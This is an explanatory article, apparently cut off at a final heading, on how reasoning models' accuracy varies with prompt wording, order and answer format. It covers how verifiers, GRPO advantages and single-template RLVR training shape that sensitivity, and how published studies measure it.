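# Training reasoning models to handle varied prompt styles

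## What prompt sensitivity is in a reasoning model

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's accuracy changes when the prompt changes but the task stays the same. It also affects reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. A reasoning model can solve a problem worded one way and fail the same problem worded another way.

For example, a multiple-choice question might ask for the capital of France and offer A) London, B) Berlin, C) Paris and D) Madrid. One prompt requires the model to finish with the letter of its choice in the form `\boxed{LETTER}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result. Another prompt contains the same question and options but requires the letter inside double brackets, as in `((X))`. Suppose the model reasons that the answer is Paris and finishes with `\boxed{C}` both times, because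 nearly every exercise in its training ended that way. The scoring program for the second prompt looks for a letter inside double brackets, finds none and records the model's correct choice as a wrong answer.

A changed prompt can also cause an error earlier, by leading the model through a different chain of reasoning to the wrong answer, Berlin. Accuracy alone does not distinguish this error from the lost brackets, although the remedies differ. A more tolerant scoring program would accept the misplaced C, but it would not fix the reasoning that led to Berlin.

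### The parts of a prompt and how they vary

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, a guide to producing varied training prompts, divides a prompt into three parts. The preamble is the general instruction, such as "Answer the following multiple choice question". The problem is the question and its answer options. The format instruction specifies how the model should write its answer. The preamble, format instruction and layout make up the prompt template, the fixed text into which a developer inserts each problem.

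Developers usually treat one template, called the canonical prompt, as standard for a task. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025), which compares training methods for reasoning, prints the templates it used with several open models. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 templates put the problem first, then ask for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The template for NVIDIA's Nemotron models puts the advice to think step by step in the system message, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's text. These differences are small, but the paper warns that accuracy depends heavily on template design.

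Four kinds of change leave the problem alone:

| Kind of change | What differs | Example, with the question about France |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Phrasing, punctuation or capital letters in the template | "Select the best answer" becomes "Choose the correct option" |
| Position of the parts | The order of preamble, problem and format instruction | The format instruction moves from the end to the beginning |
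| Answer format | The form in which the model must write its answer | `\boxed{C}` becomes `((C))` |
| Irrelevant text | Material with no bearing on the answer | "The exam hall closes at five" stands before the question |

NVIDIA reports that an early Nemotron checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of a model) answered the same questions from internal benchmarks with 82% accuracy when the prompt said "Select the best answer", 78% with "Choose the correct option" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?". The last phrasing fits some questions badly (it would be an odd way to ask for a capital city), so part of the eight-point drop may come from an awkward prompt rather than a neutral rewording.

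NVIDIA's guide lists eight ways to position the preamble and the format instruction relative to the problem. Both can come before the problem or both after it, in either order. Either one can come before the problem with the other after it, or the two can be merged into one sentence before or after the problem.

When a prompt asks for a new answer format, scoring needs a new rule to match. The guide lists ten formats, including double brackets, bold type and "Correct Answer >> C", each with its own search pattern. Some patterns go wrong more easily than others. The one for bold type accepts any single bold letter, so it would also match a letter the model had bolded while still weighing the options.

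*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which irrelevant text distracted models, and others in which models failed to use information reliably after it was moved to another place in the prompt.

Published tests do not always separate these kinds of change. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tests language models with five variants of each prompt. For multiple-choice reasoning questions, the baseline prompt calls for only the letter of the correct option, while another variant ends with "Reasoning and answer:" and allows 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model without built-in reasoning may do better on that variant because it has room to reason, in which case the comparison measures the value of reasoning as well as the effect of the prompt. This problem mostly doesn't affect reasoning models, because they write their reasoning before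 the answer even when the prompt calls for only a letter.

### Reasoning models, verifiers and the GRPO advantage

Reasoning of this kind began as a prompting technique. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, describes how it developed from chain-of-thought prompting, where the user's prompt got the model to write out intermediate steps, to methods that train models to produce those steps on their own. In one early method, STaR, a model generated explanations and was then trained on those that had led to correct answers. Developers of current reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those with higher rewards.

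The common form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. In RLVR, a program called the verifier replaces a learned judge of quality. It extracts the answer from a response and checks whether it is correct. A correct response gets a fixed reward (10 in *Tulu 3*) and any other response gets 0. The training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

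Extracting the answer is the more error-prone part of a verifier's work. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Tulu 3 team took the last number in the response as the answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their models often ignored the required format even with examples in the prompt, so the team tried three extraction methods on each response. One of these took the text between the last two dollar signs. Compared with a single strict method, this sometimes raised the same model's reported score by as much as 10 points.

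A reward by itself does not say how far to push the model. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, settles this by comparing responses with each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as a cheaper alternative to PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second network to predict the reward. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same question. It works in four steps:

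1. The model generates a group of $G$ complete responses, called rollouts, to one prompt.
2. The verifier gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

4. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the ratio between new and old probabilities keeps a single batch from moving the model too far.

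*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's widely used open reasoning model, describes training with a typical group size of 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step. If 4 of the 16 rollouts in a group earn a reward of 1 for a correct answer and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each incorrect one about −0.58. In general, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for an incorrect one, so the rarer an outcome is within the group, the larger the magnitude of its advantage.

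When every rollout for a prompt succeeds, or every one fails, the rewards are equal and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage in the group zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards the group. With either method, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

With a strict verifier, this arithmetic penalizes a format error as much as a wrong answer. Suppose that six of the sixteen rollouts for the capital-of-France question choose Paris, but two of those six put the letter in a box when the prompt asked for double brackets. The verifier still rewards only four. The two boxed answers receive an advantage of −0.58, the same as a rollout that chose Berlin, so the update discourages their sound reasoning along with their incorrect format.

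Some developers reward format separately. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, with an accuracy reward and a format reward, added together with equal weight. The format reward was for rollouts that enclosed their reasoning in a designated pair of tags. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration. Even without a format reward, format affects the result whenever the verifier needs a particular pattern to find the answer.

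All the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, so the advantage only compares responses to the same template. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also trained with one template for every question, a short text describing a user who asks and an assistant who thinks before answering. In single-template training like this, the reward doesn't separate skill at the problem from skill at that one presentation of it, so reinforcement learning can deepen a model's dependence on the template.

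### From formatting effects to current models

Research on prompt sensitivity is older than reasoning models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early result. It defines a grammar of prompt formats that vary in separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, but not in wording. The researchers tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten randomly drawn formats per task. They used few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the new problem, and kept the examples and their order fixed.

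The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, differed by up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats. The median gap between the best and worst formats, across models and numbers of examples, was 7.5 points. Some of the changes that affected accuracy were barely noticeable. In one task, adding a space after each double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%, and in another, changing the field names from capitals to lower case raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%. Larger models, additional examples and instruction tuning (training on tasks phrased as instructions) did not remove the effect.

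In their main results, Sclar and colleagues didn't read written answers but took the valid option with the highest probability as the model's choice. The gaps therefore came from formatting changing the model's probabilities, whereas the boxed C came from a failure to find the answer in the response. However, the models they tested chose an answer at once, so the 76-point figure can't be assumed to hold for a model that works through a problem before answering.

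Reasoning models can still be sensitive to how a prompt is written. *DeepSeek-R1* lists this sensitivity among the model's limitations and states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", although solved examples had long been a standard way to raise a language model's accuracy. It advises users to describe the problem directly, specify the output format and leave out examples. The template that DeepSeek printed for R1-Zero contains no solved examples, so a few-shot prompt at least looks unlike the prompts in that part of the training, though the report does not give this as the explanation.

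Recent models vary far less on standard benchmarks. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three quite different prompts, and found no significant difference in any model's overall accuracy. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring rather than the models.

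Both findings have limits that matter for training. Five of Ku's models scored above 96% under every prompt, which leaves little room for variation. Under the two prompts that allowed free-form answers, a separate parser picked out the chosen letter, which would have hidden many format errors. The two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored between 56% and 64%. Their differences between prompts were not significant either, but their results were too variable to show that the prompts were equivalent to within two points. Most published experiments on training for robustness use open models of roughly 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, closer in size to these two than to the largest systems.

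### Changing the model or changing the prompt

Prompt sensitivity covers only prompt changes that preserve the task and the correct answer. This excludes changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem, which makes a new problem, and asking for a proof instead of a number, which makes a new task. A change of answer format is included, provided that the verifier is changed to match, because a question whose answer is Paris has the same answer in any format.

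A developer can deal with a sensitive model by searching for a phrasing that scores well, which is called prompt optimization. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), groups this with other inference-time remedies, which are applied when someone uses the model and leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Calibration corrects a model's standing bias towards certain answers. Aggregation runs the model on several phrasings of a question and combines the answers. These remedies require extra work or computation for every new task or question, and the model is still sensitive without them. Training methods instead change the weights so that the model itself handles many prompts.

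Searching for a good prompt format through small edits is also difficult. Sclar and colleagues tested whether accuracy rose or fell steadily across sequences of three formats, each a single edit away from the one before. It did so in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the order were random, so the success of one small edit does little to predict whether the next will help. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so a developer who replaces the model may have to search again.

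In Sadrieh's tests on four models, a single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples, so even a successful prompt search may disappoint. The interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average, and for more than 70% on some language-understanding tasks. The prompt with the best average score can still fail on questions that a lower-scoring prompt gets right. Where this pattern holds, no fixed prompt can recover all the lost answers. The thesis studies supervised instruction tuning, not RLVR, so the percentages may differ for a model trained against a verifier.

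## How prompt robustness is measured

Testers measure prompt robustness by giving a model the same questions under several prompts and comparing the results. Researchers reduce the comparison to one number in different ways, and the choice of measure can determine whether a model looks steady or erratic. The table shows four measures for the early Nemotron checkpoint that scored 82%, 78% and 74% under three phrasings in NVIDIA's internal tests.

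| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for 82%, 78% and 74% |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Highest accuracy minus lowest accuracy | 8 points |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of the per-prompt accuracies from their mean | 3.3 points |
| Drop from the training template | Accuracy on the training template minus mean accuracy on other templates | 6 points, if training used the first phrasing |
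| Flip rate | Share of questions that the model gets right under some prompts and wrong under others | Somewhere between 8% and 66% |

The mean of the three accuracies is 78%, so they lie 4, 0 and −4 points from it, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 0^2 + (-4)^2}{3}} \approx 3.3$$

This is the population formula, which divides by the number of prompts. Many statistics programs divide by one less than that, which gives 4.0 here. With only a few prompts, the choice of formula changes the result noticeably.

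The spread depends only on the best and worst prompts, so adding prompts can widen it but never narrow it. A fourth phrasing with 78% accuracy would leave the spread at 8 points but lower the standard deviation to 2.8. Spreads are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same prompts, or at least the same number of them.

The drop in score from the training template to other templates is the most relevant measure for single-template training, and tests on held-out templates use it. NVIDIA does not say which phrasing the checkpoint's training data contained, so the 6-point drop in the table is hypothetical. Even a large drop does not prove that training caused the dependence, because the training template may be clearer than the others. A tester can check this by measuring the gap before training. If the untrained model scored 60% on that template and 54% on the others, the 6-point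 gap existed before training.

### When answers change but the average does not

The flip rate has a wide range in the table because accuracies alone do not determine it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two prompts and scores 78% both times. It misses questions 1 to 22 under prompt A and questions 23 to 44 under prompt B. The spread and the standard deviation are zero, yet 44 of the 100 results have changed. If $b$ is the share of questions that only prompt A gets right and $c$ is the share that only prompt B gets right, the accuracies differ by $b - c$ and the flip rate is $b + c$.

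Hua and colleagues showed this with 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. They collected one model's answers to each question under 12 templates, and three people marked every answer. On 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others. The figure was 14% on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Gemma-2 answered the ARC-Challenge questions, and its score on the full benchmark had a standard deviation of only about half a point across the same templates.

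Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of stability, since nearly three quarters of the questions had the same outcome under all 12 templates. Their criterion is also strict, because a question counts as flipped if even one template gives a different outcome. But a stable average doesn't help someone who asks one question with one prompt, and for that person 48% on GPQA is high. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, such as from Berlin to London.

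### How sampling noise passes for sensitivity

Reasoning models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks, using 20 different seeds. With the prompt unchanged, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The variation was greatest on the two smallest benchmarks. One of these, the AIME'24 competition, has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by 3.3 points.

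Noise of this size can produce apparent prompt sensitivity in a model that has none. Take a model with the same true accuracy under five prompts and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. If the tester runs each prompt once, the best and worst scores will differ by nearly 12 points on average. Averaging several runs per prompt reduces the problem. With $m$ runs, the variance that the tester should expect to see between prompts is roughly

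$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the real effect of the prompt and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the variation between runs. Eight runs would cut the noise from 5 points to about 1.8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten.

NVIDIA reports scores of 82%, 78% and 74% without giving the number of questions or runs. If each score came from one run of 100 questions, its random error could be about 4 points, and chance could plausibly explain the differences. With 5,000 questions, the error would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the 8-point gap between the highest and lowest scores.

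Flip rates can also include random variation between runs. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a question, then in two runs of the same prompt, one will be right and the other wrong 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester should measure how often answers flip when the prompt stays the same, and count only flips above that rate as prompt sensitivity. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so differences between seeds cannot explain the flips they found.

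Greedy decoding, however, may understate how accurate a reasoning model is in normal use. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that less random sampling gave steadier scores but lower accuracy. They also found that accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters. A comparison of prompts therefore has to keep both the sampling settings and the hardware fixed.

### NVIDIA's comparison of three reasoning models

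In *POSIX* (2024), which proposes a prompt sensitivity index, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues complained that announcements of widely used models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity. NVIDIA included one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025), its technical report on a reasoning model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which about 3.2 billion are active at a time.

For each benchmark, NVIDIA wrote a set of prompts that varied the wording, the detail of the instructions, the position of the problem and the required answer format. The researchers ran each prompt with eight seeds and averaged the accuracy. Their sensitivity score is the standard deviation of those averages, in percentage points, so a lower score means accuracy varies less between prompts.

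| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science, no tools) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Comp-Math-24-25 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

All of Nemotron's scores are below 1, which NVIDIA describes as strong stability. NVIDIA now mixes varied prompts into the training data of its Nemotron models, but the table cannot show that this produced the result. Qwen3 did better than Nemotron on MMLU-Pro and competition mathematics, and their averages over the four benchmarks are almost the same, at 0.62 and 0.61. The three models also differ in architecture, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Showing that the varied prompts helped would require comparing two versions of one model, one trained with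 them and one without.

Some of the differences may also be noise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, if a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its average score over eight runs would have a standard deviation of 1 point. Real models vary less, because they solve some questions on almost every run and others on almost none. However, NVIDIA neither subtracts the remaining noise nor gives margins of error. Chance could easily explain a difference of 0.1 between Nemotron and Qwen3, but is less likely to explain the gap on GPQA between Nemotron's 0.42 and GPT-OSS's 1.91.

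### Ordinary variants and prompts found by search

A sensitivity figure also depends on which prompts the tester includes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* used variants that a user might plausibly write. Besides the plain baseline and a variant that asks for reasoning, one variant put the instruction before the question, another added three solved examples, and another removed the instruction and ended with "The answer is:". The paper tested ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters with greedy decoding, using the same 500 examples from each benchmark for every variant. Three benchmarks were classification tasks: SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and AG News (the topic of a news item).

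The main measure was the spread over four prompt variants. It excluded the variant that asks for reasoning, because that variant was incompatible with the scoring program. The table gives the spread in percentage points for six of the models.

| Model | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.2 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 8.4 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
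| Gemma-3-4B | 45.6 | 25.4 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 25.4 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.6 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B | 91.6 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 56.8 | 26.0 |

Larger models did not reliably have smaller spreads. The correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks and was not statistically significant on any of them. A model's rank by spread also changed with the task. Mistral-7B had one of the largest spreads on SST-2 but the smallest of the ten models on MMLU-Pro.

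The only reasoning model in the audit, the DeepSeek-R1 distillation, had the largest spread on every benchmark, but this is weak evidence that reasoning models are fragile. Under these four variants, the researchers stopped each answer after 32 tokens, when a reasoning model will often still be working. The distillation's spread may largely reflect how often each prompt produced a readable answer letter before the cut-off.

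Other researchers search for prompts with unusually large effects. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that have nothing to do with the task but still change a model's answers. A generator model wrote 24 system prompts built on a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and a filter rejected any containing task-related words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers kept the five prompts with the highest accuracy on training questions and had the generator write 24 variations on them. After three such rounds, they chose a winner on validation questions and tested it on separate ones, all without changing the tested models' weights.

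The next table gives mean accuracy over seven benchmarks. The first column of results is for the best of seven general techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. PromptWizard is a program that optimizes a prompt for each benchmark.

| Model | Best general technique | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
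| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Batorski and colleagues also searched for irrelevant prompts that made models choose option A regardless of the question. On GPQA, one such prompt led Qwen3.5-27B to choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, OLMo-3-7B chose A 73.7% of the time under the irrelevant prompt and 24.4% under the direct order. But a direct order worked better for making Qwen3.5-27B answer arithmetic problems with a prime number, which it did on 66% of problems, compared with 15% under an irrelevant prompt.

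"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the question. The generator had instructions to use themes of primacy when the goal was option A, so those prompts did hint at the behaviour the researchers wanted. The answer format may explain the accuracy gains. On GPQA with Qwen3.5-27B, nonsense strings that kept only a minimal instruction about the final output scored 55.2%, about the same as readable irrelevant prompts (54.4%), but they failed to steer the model towards option A.

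Results from a prompt search are not directly comparable with NVIDIA's standard deviations. A search shows how much a prompt can change a model's performance, while a sample of ordinary variants shows how much a typical user's phrasing matters. Batorski and colleagues chose each prompt from nearly a hundred candidates, and the chosen prompts transferred poorly. One found for OLMo-3-7B on medical questions gave that model 14% accuracy on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, compared with 90% for a prompt found for GSM8K.

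### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

For the reasoning variant in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five of the models were told to think step by step on ARC-Challenge and put the answer letter on the last line, but the scoring program looked for the letter at the start of the response. Mean accuracy fell from 80% under the other variants to 14%, and four models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

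The researchers then rescored the same responses in two ways. First, they used a program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is", which raised mean accuracy to 76%. Second, they added "Final answer:" to each response and had the model produce one letter, which gave 81%. Almost all of the collapse came from the original scoring program. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the search gave 71% and the added text gave 90%, because some of the model's responses repeated letters until they ran out of tokens, and the search program picked up the wrong letter.

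Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier research has a similar cause. They tested seven models, none of them a reasoning model, and compared conventional scoring rules with a judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response and decides whether the two answers match. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates. The standard deviation was 28 points under that rule and 0.5 points under the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but over 12 templates that would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so 17 may be a misprint for 1.7.) The judge also made the ranking of four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

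The judge's decisions closely matched those of human markers on most of the benchmarks. The choice of judge can still affect the result. Gemini's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini itself was the judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini was.

This is strong evidence against the largest sensitivity figures, but it is less informative about reasoning models trained with a verifier. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional rule compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of checking a written answer. The closest match to RLVR is MATH, where a program checks written answers for mathematical equivalence. There the rules were about as stable as the judge, so a well-built verifier need not exaggerate sensitivity. The judge also did not remove every difference. On GPQA, it raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models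 only from 0.15 to 0.50.

The objection also has a practical reply. If an exam program accepts only a letter inside double brackets, a model that writes `\boxed{C}` has failed its user, even if its reasoning about Paris is sound. A forgiving judge would hide that failure. In its guide, NVIDIA likewise treats misformatting as a defect to correct through training, and attributes the lost accuracy to models that can solve the problem but misformat the answer when the wording changes.

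Whether the model or the scorer is at fault depends on what the prompt asked for. In the ARC-Challenge collapse, the prompt told the models to reason first, and the scorer penalized them for doing so. The boxed C was the model's fault because it broke an explicit instruction. Scoring every response with both a strict program and a lenient judge helps separate format failures from faulty reasoning. Suppose the strict program gives a model 80% under one prompt and 66% under another, while the lenient judge gives it 82% and 81%. Of the 14-point drop in the strict score, one point comes from worse answers and 13 come from format. NVIDIA published no lenient scores beside its 82%, 78% and 74%, so we can't tell how much of the 8-point gap came from misplaced letters.

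## How training on a single prompt creates the weakness

A model trained on a single prompt template can earn full reward without learning to handle any other template. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, give two mathematical results that help explain why. The first shows how a format check can obscure how well the reward indicates correctness. The second shows that two models can earn the same training reward and still behave differently when a prompt asks for an unfamiliar format. The paper studies models that answer questions about images, but neither result depends on the images.

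### A zero reward has three possible causes

A verifier that looks for an answer in a particular format makes two checks. Let $V_f$ be 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if it does not, and let $V_c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the product of the two:

$$V = V_f \cdot V_c$$

When the prompt about the capital of France asks for a boxed letter, only one of the four possible outcomes below earns a reward.

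| End of the response | Format check | Correctness check | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{C}` (Paris) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `\boxed{B}` (Berlin) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `((C))` (Paris) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `((B))` (Berlin) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives the three unrewarded responses the same negative advantage. To estimate how much this obscures correctness, Tang and colleagues split the variance of the reward into two parts. Let $p_f$ be the probability that a rollout passes the format check and $p_c$ the probability that its answer is correct, and assume for now that the two are independent. The variance is then

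$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \underbrace{p_f\,p_c(1-p_c)}_{\text{within a format result}} + \underbrace{p_c^2\,p_f(1-p_f)}_{\text{between format results}}$$

The first part comes from rollouts that pass the format check, some of which are correct and some wrong. Rollouts that fail it add nothing to this part, since they all get zero. The second part comes from the difference in average reward between rollouts that pass the format check and rollouts that fail it. Only the first part carries information about correctness, and its share of the total is

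$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}$$

Suppose half the answers are correct, so $p_c = 0.5$. If only 20% of rollouts pass the format check, the two parts are 0.05 and 0.04, and the share is about 0.56. If 90% pass, the parts are 0.225 and 0.0225, and the share rises to about 0.91.

The share also depends on how easy the question is for the model:

| Probability of a correct answer | Share when 20% pass the format check | Share when 90% pass |
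|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

When a model usually knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form, its reward depends mostly on format. This is partly appropriate, because format is what the model needs to improve, but training on a single template improves only one format.

The two checks are often not independent. A model that runs out of tokens before it finishes, for example, fails both. When the checks are dependent, $p_c$ in the formula must be the accuracy among rollouts that pass the format check. If overall accuracy is still 50% and 20% of rollouts have the right format, but 80% of those are correct, the share falls from 0.56 to 0.24.

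Tang and colleagues describe this share as only a proxy for the training signal, since the size of an update also depends on how the model's probabilities respond. The problem also fades as training proceeds, because once nearly every rollout has the required format, nearly all the variance comes from differences in correctness. The formula can explain why a model concentrates on format at first, but not why it would fail on a different format later.

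### Two models with the same training reward

The other result concerns that later failure. Two models could be trained on prompts that always ask for a boxed letter, and one could learn to follow any format instruction while the other learns to write a box regardless. If both answer every training question correctly, both earn the maximum reward, so the training objective doesn't favor either.

Now suppose that some test prompts ask for double brackets, and that the two models behave identically on all other prompts. When asked for double brackets, the instruction-following model writes `((C))` and earns the maximum reward. The box-only model writes `\boxed{C}` and earns the minimum, although it too has chosen Paris. If $m$ is the share of test prompts that ask for the unseen format, the average rewards differ by

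$$m\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

If rewards are 0 or 1 and 30% of test prompts require double brackets, the gap is 0.3, or 30 percentage points of accuracy. If the test contains several unseen formats that the box-only model ignores, $m$ is their combined share of test prompts.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The training prompts cover only some of the possible templates.
- At least one missing template requires a format that is incompatible with every training format.
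- The kind of model being trained is capable of both behaviours, with perfect answers on the training prompts.
- The verifier gives the maximum reward to a correct answer in the requested format and the minimum to any response in an incompatible one.

A response that put the letter in both a box and double brackets could satisfy both formats, so the example assumes that the box-only model writes only the box.

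This result shows only that such a failure is possible. The instruction-following model solves the training problem equally well, and the proof does not establish which of the two a training run will produce. A model that followed format instructions before reinforcement learning may continue to, especially if the objective penalizes drift from the starting point. But if training tends to settle on the simpler of two equally rewarded behaviours, the model may learn to always write a box. Tang and colleagues also prove a version of this, but they do not claim that real training favours simpler behaviours.

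Giving partial credit for a correct answer in any format would not close the gap by itself, because both models would receive it. Training on a few more templates might not either, if the test still included an incompatible format that was missing from training. In practice, the losses can be much smaller than 30 points. In the paper's tests, models trained with single-template GRPO lost about 3 points on average when the template changed.

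### How quickly a model learns the training format

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, measured how much of the early progress in reinforcement learning could come from format. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions). One run rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded any response whose mathematical format a program judged valid, even if the answer was wrong.

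The two runs improved almost identically for about 15 steps, which took only about 1,900 problems at 128 per step. According to Xin and colleagues, this early phase produced roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run had barely improved further after 100 steps.

The GRPO advantage suggests one reason why the model could learn format first. If half the answers are correct and 20% have the right format, only one rollout in ten earns a reward, and its advantage is $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$. Once 90% of rollouts have the right format, with accuracy unchanged, that advantage falls to about 1.1. Every rewarded rollout has the required format, so the large early updates all make that format more likely, even when the rollouts' reasoning differs.

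Xin and colleagues repeated the comparison with other base models. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems. The last column shows the gain from the format-only reward as a percentage of the gain from the correctness reward.

| Base model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format-only reward | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
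| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

However, a format-only reward can raise accuracy for reasons other than better formatting. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on 500 problems from MATH. Rewarding any response that contained a non-empty box raised accuracy by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. But random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, even though they carry no information about format or mathematics.

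Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out useful habits the model had already learned, particularly reasoning in computer code, which rose from 65% to more than 90% of its responses. Uninformative rewards like these almost never helped Llama and OLMo models. The 85% figure comes from a Qwen model, so it may overstate how much format matters for other models, and the percentages for OctoThinker and Mathstral were indeed lower.

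Xin and colleagues used the same template for training and testing, so their results show how fast a model can adapt to one template, but not whether it gets worse at others.

### What the choice of template changes

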